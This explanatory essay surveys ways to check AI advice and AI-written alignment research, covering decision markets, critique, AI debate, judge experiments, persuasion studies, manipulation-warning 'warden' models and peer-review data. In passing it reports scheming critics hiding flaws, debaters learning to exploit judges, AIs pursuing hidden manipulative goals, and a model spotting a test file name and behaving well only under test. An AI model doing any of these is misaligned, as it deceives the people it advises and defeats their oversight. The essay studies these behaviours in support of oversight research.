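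Chen, Kash and colleagues show in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* how a trader could manipulate a decision market. A manager wants to hire whichever of two software developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The markets give developer A a 60 per cent chance and developer B an 80 per cent chance. A trader agrees about B but thinks A's true chance is 70 per cent. Bets on the developer who isn't hired are cancelled, so correcting A's price earns nothing if the manager hires B. But if the trader also pushes B's price below 70 per cent, the manager will hire A. The trader can then expect a profit, and the false bets against B cost nothing. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* also describes this weakness. Other traders could bet against the manipulator and push B's price back up, but nobody can correct the last trade before the decision.

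Chen and colleagues can remove this incentive with the same method of random choice and adjusted scores. Again, the amount the organisation might have to pay its traders rises as the chance of taking a low-rated option falls, and it has no upper limit as that chance approaches zero.

The main objection to Hanson's proposal is that these markets produce conditional forecasts when the decision maker needs causal ones. In the mobilisation example, traders who couldn't tell a real danger from a bluff would put the chance of war at 52 per cent if the government mobilised and 18 per cent if it didn't. They would be right, because mobilisation would suggest that the government had seen signs of an attack. But if the government followed the market prices, it would decide against mobilising because of a danger that came mostly from the situation, not from mobilising.

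Hanson replies that the organisation should announce exactly when it will decide and let insiders trade. If insiders know as much as the decision makers do, their trades will make the prices reflect that knowledge before the decision, so the decision will reveal nothing new. In a dangerous crisis the prices would then be 60 and 50 per cent, which correctly show the effect of mobilising.

This is a good reply for a company choosing between two products, where many employees know the relevant facts. It is less convincing for a government in a crisis. Officials who traded on secret intelligence would reveal it to the rival through the prices. The government could instead give the intelligence privately to an AI adviser and ask for both forecasts, but then no traders would be betting against the adviser's mistakes.

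## Critique and debate: having others attack the advice

A government that can't use a betting market can still ask a few officials with clearance, or a second AI system, to attack its adviser's recommendation. These critics can examine the options, premises and values behind the advice as well as the forecasts.

The table lists several ways to organise such an attack and what each requires of the judge, the person who decides whether to accept the advice.

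| Method | What the critics do | What the judge has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | Look for faults in the recommendation and report them | Whether each fault is real, and whether it matters |
| Devil's advocacy | Argue against the recommendation because someone told them to, whatever they believe | Whether the objections are good, without knowing if anybody believes them |
| Red-teaming | Try to make the plan fail, for example by working out how a rival would respond | Whether the same failure could happen outside the exercise |
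| Debate | Argue for opposing answers and reply to each other | Which answer is right |

### Is finding a flaw easier than giving good advice?

An official who could never have designed a training subsidy may still notice that the budget counts some trainees twice. If finding a flaw is generally easier than producing good advice, people could use weaker critics to check a stronger adviser. The argument needs four premises:

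1. Bad advice contains a flaw that someone can point to.
2. The critic can find the flaw without much more skill or time than the adviser had.
3. The critic will report the real flaw and won't invent others.
4. The judge can tell a real flaw from an invented one and see how much it matters.

All four are plausible when the flaw is a trainee counted twice, but less so for advice on strategy. An adviser may give slightly too much weight to one consideration throughout a memo, making the recommendation wrong even though no single sentence is wrong.

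Finding flaws can be harder than producing correct work. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which language models often failed to show what was wrong with subtly incorrect programs, even when they could write correct ones. If developers reward a critic whenever the judge agrees with it, training will favour objections that sound convincing, even if they are made up. A scheming critic could also hide flaws to protect a scheming adviser.

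These doubts matter most when the critic finds nothing. Suppose half of an adviser's recommendations are sound, and a critic catches 60 per cent of the unsound ones without ever objecting to a sound one. If the critic has no objection, the chance that the recommendation is sound rises from 50 per cent to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 71 per cent.

A critic that caught 90 per cent would raise it to 91 per cent. The ministry could estimate the catch rate by planting errors in old memos, but planted errors are probably easier to find than the ones nobody has thought of.

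### Devil's advocates and Team B

The original devil's advocate was an official of the Catholic Church who argued against making someone a saint. Organisations borrowed the idea so that somebody would always speak against a popular plan. In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments on the practice and found that people made better decisions when they heard a devil's advocate criticise an expert's recommendation than when they heard only the recommendation.

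But an assigned critic seems to help less than a sincere one. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared role-playing devil's advocates with people who really disagreed with their group. The sincere dissenters prompted the others to think of more and better solutions. Facing a devil's advocate sometimes led people to think of more support for the view they already held.

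This is a problem for AI critics, because a judge who has told an AI system to object knows that it would have objected to any advice. The ministry might get closer to sincere dissent by asking several systems for their own recommendations and then hearing from any that disagree with the adviser. But critics built from the same model as the adviser may share its mistakes.

Sincere critics can be wrong too. In 1976 the CIA gave outside experts, known as "Team B", the secret evidence its own analysts had used to estimate Soviet strategic strength. The best-known Team B panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the CIA had badly underestimated Soviet ambitions. Most of the panel's members were hawkish before they saw the evidence. The panel found no sign that the Soviet Union had a new way to detect submarines without sound, yet suggested it might already be secretly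 using one. It also predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the actual number.

In 1989 a CIA review found that the agency's estimates since the mid-1970s had generally overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. Team B had therefore attacked an estimate that was probably already too high and argued for a higher one. It reasonably objected that analysts assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans, but critics can be right about a weak assumption and still reach a worse conclusion than the people who made it.

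### How AI debate is meant to work

In 2018 the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed AI debate as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human or a weaker AI decides which answer is right. Developers can then use these verdicts to train the debaters.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with a large change to a computer program. One AI writes the change, and the other claims that part of it gives the wrong result for a certain input. The first AI defends it by going through the calculation. The second disputes a single step, which uses a library of ready-made code, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the organisation runs a different version from the one documented.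 The judge can quickly check which version is installed without understanding the rest of the program.

In a debate, each reply narrows the disagreement until the judge can settle it. Irving and his colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power could use debates to solve far harder problems than it could alone. But their proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

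The ministry could use this method on an estimate of how much training raises earnings. The critic might dispute the comparison group, then one set of records, and finally whether 300 people in those records had found work before the training began. A debate about whether a rival state is bluffing may never narrow to a fact the government can look up.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, which creates the problem of obfuscated arguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines these as arguments that both debaters know are flawed, even though neither has enough computing power to find the flaw.

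Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime. It divides the claim into two parts: the number has no factors below some value X, and it has none between X and its square root. The honest debater can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them may be beyond any existing computer. The honest debater therefore knows that one part is false but can't say which.

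In this case the honest debater could explain the test to the judge. In a debate about research strategy, the honest debater might only sense, from many earlier cases, that the argument goes wrong somewhere. The judge would then hear one side defend a long argument and the other insist that it must contain a mistake, and could hear the same thing if the argument were sound.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a partial remedy. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then has to pick a claim whose probability is too high or too low, and the two debate that claim further.

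Suppose an argument has 100 steps and fails if any of them is false. The estimator has determined that one step is false but can't identify which, so it gives each a 99 per cent chance of being true. If the prover can't identify the false step either, it can't show that any of these probabilities is wrong, and the estimator wins.

Some sound arguments will lose too. Suppose all 100 steps are true and the estimator gives each a 99 per cent chance of being true. If we treat the steps as independent, the chance that they are all true comes out at only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. The method can't distinguish this argument from the flawed one, so it rejects both. It reliably accepts a sound argument only if small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't change the conclusion much, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. An earlier version of their paper defined stability wrongly,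 which created an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors later found and corrected it.

Stability seems a sensible requirement for advice. The foundation should be wary of a research programme that succeeds only if 20 uncertain things all go right, and more impressed by several separate reasons, each nearly enough on its own. But the guarantee also depends on the judge correctly answering the small questions at the end, and in research strategy people may get those wrong too.

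### Experiments with judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early experiments on debate. Judges did better after a debate if the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that such debates between strong AI models also helped weaker AI judges. Kenton and colleagues found the same year that when the debaters had no extra information, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer directly. AI models have since improved a great deal, but this difference still matters because an adviser on strategy often has no decisive document that the judge hasn't read.

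Later experiments used judges who started with strong or mistaken beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks protect less well than surgical ones. In some sessions, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In others, a single copy argued for an answer chosen at random, so it was wrong about half the time. The judges could ask questions in both kinds of session.

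The share of correct judgements rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after a debate, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after a session with the single adviser. The single adviser did the most damage when it argued against people who were right, who then kept their correct answer only 49 per cent of the time.

Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after the single adviser. However, the debate score is only slightly better than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50 per cent.

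These claims were controversial among the public, but experts had already checked them against scientific papers, and the debaters could cite sources. The study therefore shows that debate can help people accept existing evidence. It is less informative about questions on which there is little evidence.

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people as judges on less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half of the judges in each group began with a false general belief, for example that such aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated in turns of no more than 100 words. Judges picked the correct statement from a pair 41.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. A single adviser assigned to one side did not significantly change judges' accuracy.

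The improvement is real, but the judges started below the 50 per cent they could have got by guessing and finished only about eight points above it. More confident judges were right more often. In a larger pool of judges who had read a debate, 74.0 per cent of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right, compared with 61.3 per cent overall.

Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, possibly by chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss the debates. On panels of three copies of one model, a judge who was the only one with the right answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, while a judge who was the only one with the wrong answer corrected it just 17.7 per cent of the time. Carro and colleagues think this could challenge the idea that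 lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence is tentative, since panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern.

### Debate compared with simply asking the model

Both studies compared debate with an adviser that had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A ministry that didn't use debate would more likely ask a good model for its answer and read its reasons, which Recchia and colleagues call open consultancy. In 2025 they knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which a method for supervising AI had beaten open consultancy.

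They ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people each answered four difficult two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave an initial answer, questioned an AI model for as long as they liked, and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model answered three out of four correctly, and told participants that it was usually but not always right. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it.

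People were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 71 per cent after talking to the model, but they would have scored 75 per cent by accepting every answer it gave. The arguments for both sides didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. They seemed to help when the model was wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

Perhaps these participants had too little time or no way to check the facts. The second experiment therefore used 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasons, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without other AI tools. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that might help them check its answer.

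| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Accept GPT-4's answer every time | 75% |
| Read GPT-4's answer, then research it | 74% |
| Read GPT-4's answer, then research it with GPT-4's suggested questions | 73% |
| Research without any AI help (ten people) | 73% |

The suggested questions didn't help, and they slightly hurt the first wave of participants. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert somewhere useful, which may be one reason. The group without AI help was very small, but two of its members scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two others scored only 50 and 58 per cent.

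Most worryingly, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. A $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. People who found support for one of GPT-4's claims may have taken it as support for the whole answer.

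These experiments set a fairer standard for debate, but they don't show that it fails. They used models from 2023 and questions with two possible answers, and they tested only simple forms of help. Neither included a full debate in which each side could reply.

Critique improves decisions only if it corrects more mistakes than it causes. Suppose an adviser recommends one of two options to a ministry in each of 100 decisions and is right 75 times. If critics persuade the ministry to reject 10 of the 25 bad recommendations but also 12 of the 75 good ones, the ministry makes 73 right decisions instead of 75. The better the adviser is, the more good recommendations there are to reject by mistake.

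The foundation can have its judges read the case for each research programme before they learn which one the adviser prefers. This precaution is inexpensive, but it won't work perfectly because judges may guess the preference. Recchia and colleagues warn that people's beliefs about what a model would say could influence them even if they never see its answer.

### Persuasion when the judge can't check the facts

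Debate assumes that the side with the truth has an advantage in persuading the judge. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied what makes AI persuasive in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again.

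Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could donate some of a one-pound bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised about 7 pence more per person and the AI raised about 21 pence more.

The AI's advantage on policy seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The total number of claims a speaker made was a better predictor of persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims. People were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims they heard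 correlated only weakly (0.05) with their sense that the speaker had lied or made things up.

The AI's influence on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following five to ten months, but this wouldn't help a minister who decides on the day of the conversation.

The study shows that a speaker can persuade people by making many claims they can't check. It doesn't show that the AI led people away from the truth, because the policy proposals had no correct answer. It also didn't test debates in which two AI systems could expose each other's false claims. Even so, the judge of a debate about strategy might choose the side that made more claims. Training debaters to win may make this worse. Carro and colleagues mention 2026 research in which debaters trained with a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

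Winning a debate is better evidence of truth when the judge can check the points that decide it. The ministry could limit each side to ten factual claims and have its staff check all of them. This would remove the advantage of making more claims, but it wouldn't help with claims that nobody can check, such as how a rival would react to a threat.

### A third AI that warns the judge

A different approach is to have another AI watch the conversation and warn the judge about manipulation. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Wardens* with 120 people, who each made four decisions with an AI's help: hiring a candidate, choosing an investment, picking a business strategy to present to a board, and deciding which files a coding assistant could open. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate.

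The manipulative AI succeeded 65.4 per cent of the time. When a second AI, the warden, could send the person private warnings, this fell to 30.4 per cent. The warden was weaker than the manipulator and couldn't see its private reasoning, so a ministry might not need a warden as capable as its adviser. In simulations that replaced the human participants with AI systems, weak wardens also did nearly as well as strong ones.

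But the warden also raised false alarms. When the first AI was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often on average. In the hiring task, the warden often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the decision. That would be a serious fault in a strategy discussion, which consists largely of weighing strengths and weaknesses.

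Whether a warden is worth having depends on how often advisers manipulate people. Suppose an adviser manipulates them in 50 of 1,000 decisions. At the rates in this experiment, the warden would prevent about 18 manipulated decisions but spoil about 82 good ones, so it would be worthwhile only if preventing a manipulated decision mattered nearly five times as much as keeping a good one. If both mattered equally, the adviser would have to manipulate people in about one decision in five for the warden to be worthwhile. A government deciding whether to risk a war might accept many false alarms to avoid one manipulated decision, but the ministry might not accept them when setting its training budget.

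A warden also looks for manipulation rather than error. It might find nothing wrong with an adviser that is honestly mistaken.

### Choosing between two research programmes

Suppose the foundation's adviser recommends the programme that studies the internal computations of AI models, partly because nobody else is paying for such work. A critic finds that two other funders already support it. The foundation can check this in the funders' published grants without having to trust the critic. The finding removes one reason for the recommendation, but it doesn't show that the programme on supervising more capable systems is better.

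The critic might also notice a missing option. Before committing all its money, the foundation could pay for a one-year test of whether existing methods can detect deception in models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive. The foundation can then compare this option with the other two, whether the critic was sincere or playing devil's advocate.

Critique is less useful for deciding how much each consideration should count. Suppose the adviser gives the programme on internal computations a 10 per cent chance of a major success and values that success at 100 units. It gives the programme on supervision a 40 per cent chance of a success worth 20 units. The expected values are

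0.10 × 100 = 10 and 0.40 × 20 = 8.

A critic argues that the 10 per cent should be 7 per cent, which would reduce the first figure to 7 and reverse the ranking. To estimate a success rate this low to within 1.5 percentage points either way, the foundation would need results from about 1,300 comparable programmes, far more than exist. Two capable debaters could argue for either figure indefinitely, and the judge might choose the one with the more vivid story. The value of 100 units is also open to dispute and can't be looked up.

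The exchange could still help the foundation by showing that the recommendation depends on an estimate that nobody can justify to within three points. The foundation might then split its money between the programmes. It could also ask researchers who know both fields for their own estimates before showing them the adviser's.

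## Expert review of research directions

Before the foundation asks outside researchers about its two programmes, it should decide what it wants them to judge. They could judge whether a published result is correct, whether a proposed project will work, or whether a whole direction deserves years of effort.

A reviewer's skill at spotting incorrect results is only weak evidence that they can choose a research direction. If a paper reports that a tool detected deception in 80 per cent of test cases, a reviewer can check this by reading the code and rerunning the test. It is harder to judge whether a research group can build a better tool within two years, but a foundation that funds the group will find out by then. To judge whether deception detectors deserve a decade of funding, a reviewer also has to estimate whether future AI systems will deceive people in ways that such tools can detect,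 whether other funders would pay for the work anyway, and what else the money could achieve. The foundation may never learn whether those estimates were right.

### Sound results in a mistaken field

Experts can confirm that a result is sound without settling which research should follow, as the history of the luminiferous aether shows. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared the speed of light in different directions. The speeds should have differed slightly if the Earth was moving through an aether, but they found almost no difference. The measurement was sound, but Hendrik Lorentz, one of the leading physicists of the time, kept the aether and explained the result by proposing that objects shrink slightly in the direction they are moving. An expert reviewer in 1895 could have confirmed the measurement and still recommended more research on the aether.

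Bowkis and colleagues argue that physics recovered because its hypotheses are fairly easy to test, so later work kept exposing mistakes. They think this kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify with much confidence.

A research direction can be worth funding even if its main idea is false. James Clerk Maxwell used mechanical models of the aether while working out his theory of electricity and magnetism, and physicists still use his equations. A funder who rejected all aether research in 1860 would have been right that the aether doesn't exist, but might have turned down Maxwell's work. The foundation therefore can't judge a programme only by asking experts whether its assumptions are true.

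### Two committees, the same papers

Some of the best evidence on how far expert reviewers agree comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers had two separate committees review about a tenth of the submitted papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the first experiment, which they ran. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report on the second.

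| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random choice | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The figures for random choice depend on how many papers the committees accept. In 2021 they accepted 22.7 per cent on average, so two committees drawing lots would have disagreed on

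2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1 per cent

of the papers. The real committees did better than that, but a different committee would still have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

Many of the disagreements were close calls. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted two decisions as consistent if either committee had marked its decision as borderline, disagreement in 2021 fell to 16.0 per cent. But on 24 papers, the members of each committee agreed among themselves and the two committees still reached opposite decisions. Sometimes one committee found a major problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, so experts don't always agree even on whether a result is correct.

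The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee picked 29 of the 882 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. This matters to the foundation because it wants to find the best use of its money, not just rule out weak proposals.

### Quality, importance and later influence

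In 2014, reviewers scored each paper's quality from 1 to 10, marked whether it might have a major impact, and rated their confidence in their own review. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the number of citations to each of the 414 accepted papers. The table shows how each kind of score correlates with the other committee's score and with later citations, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

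| Score | Correlation between the two committees | Correlation with later citations of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Potential impact | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 0.39 | 0.25 |

The impact question is closest to what the foundation wants to know, but the committees agreed on it less than on quality. Part of the gap may arise because impact was scored yes or no, which usually produces a lower correlation than a score out of ten. Reviewers who thought a paper would have an impact were right slightly more often than chance, while the quality scores had no detectable relationship with citations.

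Among the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, quality scores correlated weakly with citations (0.22). They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but struggled to identify good ones. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

This is weaker evidence against expert judgement than it first appears. The accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a correlation is hard to detect within a narrow range of scores. Citations also measure attention more than truth or usefulness. In 1890, for example, a paper on the aether could have earned many citations from other aether researchers, even though the aether does not exist.

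The reviewers' confidence was the best predictor of later citations, even though they were rating their own certainty and not the paper. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers make reviewers feel more certain and also attract more citations. If so, reviewers' confidence could be misleading for AI-written proposals, which may be clear even when the idea is bad.

### Would more reviewers help?

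To see why reviewers disagree, Cortes and Lawrence divided each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = quality on which reviewers agree + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's own opinion of the paper

The variances of these parts, which measure how much each contributes to the differences between scores, were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After a correction for leniency, about 50 per cent of the remaining variance reflects agreed quality (1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27)), and the rest reflects the individual reviewer's opinion.

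Averaging several reviewers should cancel out some of that opinion. With three independent reviewers, the share that reflects agreed quality rises to

1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 75 per cent,

so the average scores from two committees of three should have a correlation of about 0.75. The real figure was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence consider this close to the 0.50 that their model gives, but 0.50 is the prediction for two individual reviewers, not for two committees. Perhaps members of a committee influenced one another during discussion and so agreed with each other more than with outsiders. If so, a panel's agreement makes its judgement look more reliable than it is.

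Research on grants also casts doubt on whether discussion solves the problem. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that reviewers in many fields often disagree. They cite Fogelholm and colleagues (2012), who found that panel discussion did not make reviews of medical grant proposals more reliable. Grant reviewers have a harder task than conference reviewers in one respect, because they judge work that nobody has done yet.

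The foundation could ask its experts to write down their scores before they talk to each other. It could also ask for separate scores for clarity, rigour, significance and originality, as Cortes and Lawrence suggest, then decide for itself how much each should count. NeurIPS reviewers had to combine these qualities into one number, and some of their disagreement may have come from weighing them differently.

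Perfect agreement wouldn't prove the experts right either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree completely if both simply counted each paper's references. They add that some inconsistency can be useful when mistakes are inevitable, because it stops reviewers from rejecting the same kind of good paper every time. Today, a researcher with an unusual idea can try another funder, but that would help less if every funder consulted the same AI adviser.

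### AI researchers with a measurable target

AI systems can already do some alignment research well when people have decided what to measure. In an August 2026 experiment, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known faults of language models, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past safety training.

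For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then tested the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agent used the results to plan its next attempt.

A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. A method that raised the model's result from 60 to 80 per cent, for example, scored one half because it closed half the gap to a perfect result. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that failed to improve the model on even one benchmark therefore scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's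 general abilities, and they kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents.

The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The gains persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop a method. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the best AI method beat the best human method after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

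Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the AI. The agents could learn from each result and try again, while the people couldn't. The best AI score was the highest of roughly 150 attempts, so it probably includes some luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, so the AI had little to beat. Still, the agents cost about $4 an hour and the human researchers $150 an hour, so a funder might reasonably prefer many AI attempts to one human attempt.

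Another part of the experiment seems directly relevant to choosing a research direction. The researchers started 30 runs from a human expert's idea and let the agents choose their own starting point in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, and Chen and colleagues suggest that current AI agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers.

But a "research direction" in this experiment was a training method to try first. People had already chosen the faults, the benchmarks and the models. Their choice of benchmarks mattered because when agents worked on only one, the improvement did not carry over more widely. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks while AI agents search for methods.

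The results would therefore help the foundation after it had settled on a target. If it wanted to reduce deception as measured by five agreed tests, it could reasonably let AI agents choose the methods. It would still have to decide whether improving scores on those tests would make a much more capable AI system safer. The scores also involve some judgement, since another language model grades the answers on some of the benchmarks.

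Bowkis and colleagues suggest a test closer to the foundation's question. Researchers would give an AI agent the notes, code and meeting records from part of a completed project, then compare how well the agent and people continue the project. The foundation could use such records to see whether its adviser proposes experiments that turned out to be useful. But if the adviser proposed something the original team never tried, nobody would know where it would have led. As with other backtests, the project would have to be recent, so the test couldn't show which directions will look wise in 20 years.

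### Empirical and conceptual research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Sometimes they only have to see whether a number has gone up, as Chen and colleagues did. In what he calls normal science, they have to interpret results, but they can test an interpretation with further experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research they can do neither, so they can only think about the arguments and discuss them. His main examples of conceptual research are philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debates.

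Carlsmith thinks people have a much weaker record of evaluating conceptual research, because they keep disagreeing about it without reaching an answer. Not every new concept is hard to evaluate, though. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, because physicists could test its predictions.

Much alignment research is empirical by this definition. Researchers can train a model to behave badly, examine its internal computations and test a possible remedy, often within days. Other work is conceptual, such as describing a danger that nobody can test yet. Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* (2025) classes research agendas and overall safety strategies as conceptual. The foundation's choice between two programmes would also be conceptual.

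Carlsmith recommends making the most of empirical research first. His argument has four steps:

1. People can evaluate empirical alignment research fairly well, so they have a better chance of automating it safely.
2. Once they have done so, AI systems can carry out a huge number of experiments.
3. Many of those experiments can test ways of evaluating conceptual research. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI help allows people to find them.
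4. With better methods of evaluation, people can then automate conceptual research more safely.

This plan is better than handing everything to AI at once because people would learn how well their checks work before relying on them for the hardest questions. The plan works only if the first stage doesn't need major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that it won't, but accepts that he could be wrong.

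Under the plan, the foundation also has to decide now which experiments the AI systems should run first. Carlsmith agrees that conceptual work can help to set those priorities. At the start, people would have to make most of these choices themselves, and the NeurIPS experiments showed that people have a limited ability to recognise the best work.

### Conceptual choices inside experiments

One objection to Carlsmith's plan is that empirical research is full of conceptual choices. Suppose one laboratory reports that a model deceives people in 30 per cent of conversations, another reports 5 per cent, and both get the same numbers when they repeat their tests. The first might have counted every false statement, while the second counted only statements that the model had contradicted in its private reasoning. The first may therefore have measured ignorance as well as deception. Nobody would discover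 this from more data unless they asked what the tests were measuring.

Carlsmith answers that his distinction depends on how people evaluate research, not on the kind of thinking that produces it. If an AI system suggests that the first laboratory confused ignorance with deception, researchers can test the idea, for example by asking the model being studied about the same facts in a setting where it has no reason to lie. If it gives the same false answers, it probably doesn't know the truth.

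Expert review works well when the AI points out a problem. It helps less when the AI reads a paper and reports that nothing is missing, because people can't easily tell whether the AI has overlooked something. A foundation that asks an AI to review a research programme could receive ten valid criticisms and still not learn about an assumption that makes the programme worthless.

Carlsmith's essay offers some reassurance, because biology and other sciences also depend on people asking the right questions. Companies that want AI to discover medicines therefore have a commercial reason to make it good at asking them, and alignment research may benefit. But Carlsmith cautions that the solutions might come too late, and that a mistake about the safety of a powerful AI system could do more harm than a failed experiment in biology.

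### Why reviewers may miss more errors in AI research

An expert who is good at checking human research may be worse at checking research by AI. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons. The first is that training on human approval may leave behind the errors people don't notice.

Suppose reviewers read 100 papers by people and 100 by AI systems, and 20 papers in each group contain a serious error. The reviewers catch 12 of the errors in the human papers but only 4 in the AI papers, because the AI systems' training has removed most of their obvious errors.

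| | Human papers | AI papers |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 100 | 100 |
| Rejected for a serious error | 12 | 4 |
| Accepted | 88 | 96 |
| Accepted with a serious error | 8 (9%) | 16 (17%) |

Both groups made the same number of serious errors. But more of the AI papers passed review, so a funder who judged researchers by acceptance rate would think the AI was better.

AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". If the model being tested can see the file name, it may detect the test and behave well. A human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer may not check for it, though it would be easy to correct once somebody noticed.

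The amount of AI research is another problem. If AI systems submitted 1,000 papers with the same error rate as in the table, 160 papers with serious errors would pass review, and reviewers would probably have less time for each paper. At NeurIPS in 2014, reviews that arrived after the deadline were shorter and gave higher scores, although the reviewers were less confident in them. This is consistent with hurried reviewers overlooking faults, though late reviewers may differ from punctual ones in other ways.

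Future AI systems may also produce arguments that no person can follow, for example because they use unfamiliar concepts or depend on patterns across more data than anyone could read. Reviewers would then have to rely on what they know about how the AI produced the argument. Carlsmith compares this with judging a physics textbook by its authors' reputation instead of by reading it. People often have good reason to believe that a human colleague is trying to do honest work, but they may have less evidence that an AI system is.

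Bowkis and colleagues support these points with reasoning and examples, not with an experiment comparing how many human and AI errors reviewers miss. The consequences also depend on how readers respond. If readers know that many AI papers contain hidden errors, they may give all AI papers less weight. This would make overconfidence less likely, but readers would also benefit less from the correct papers because they couldn't identify them.

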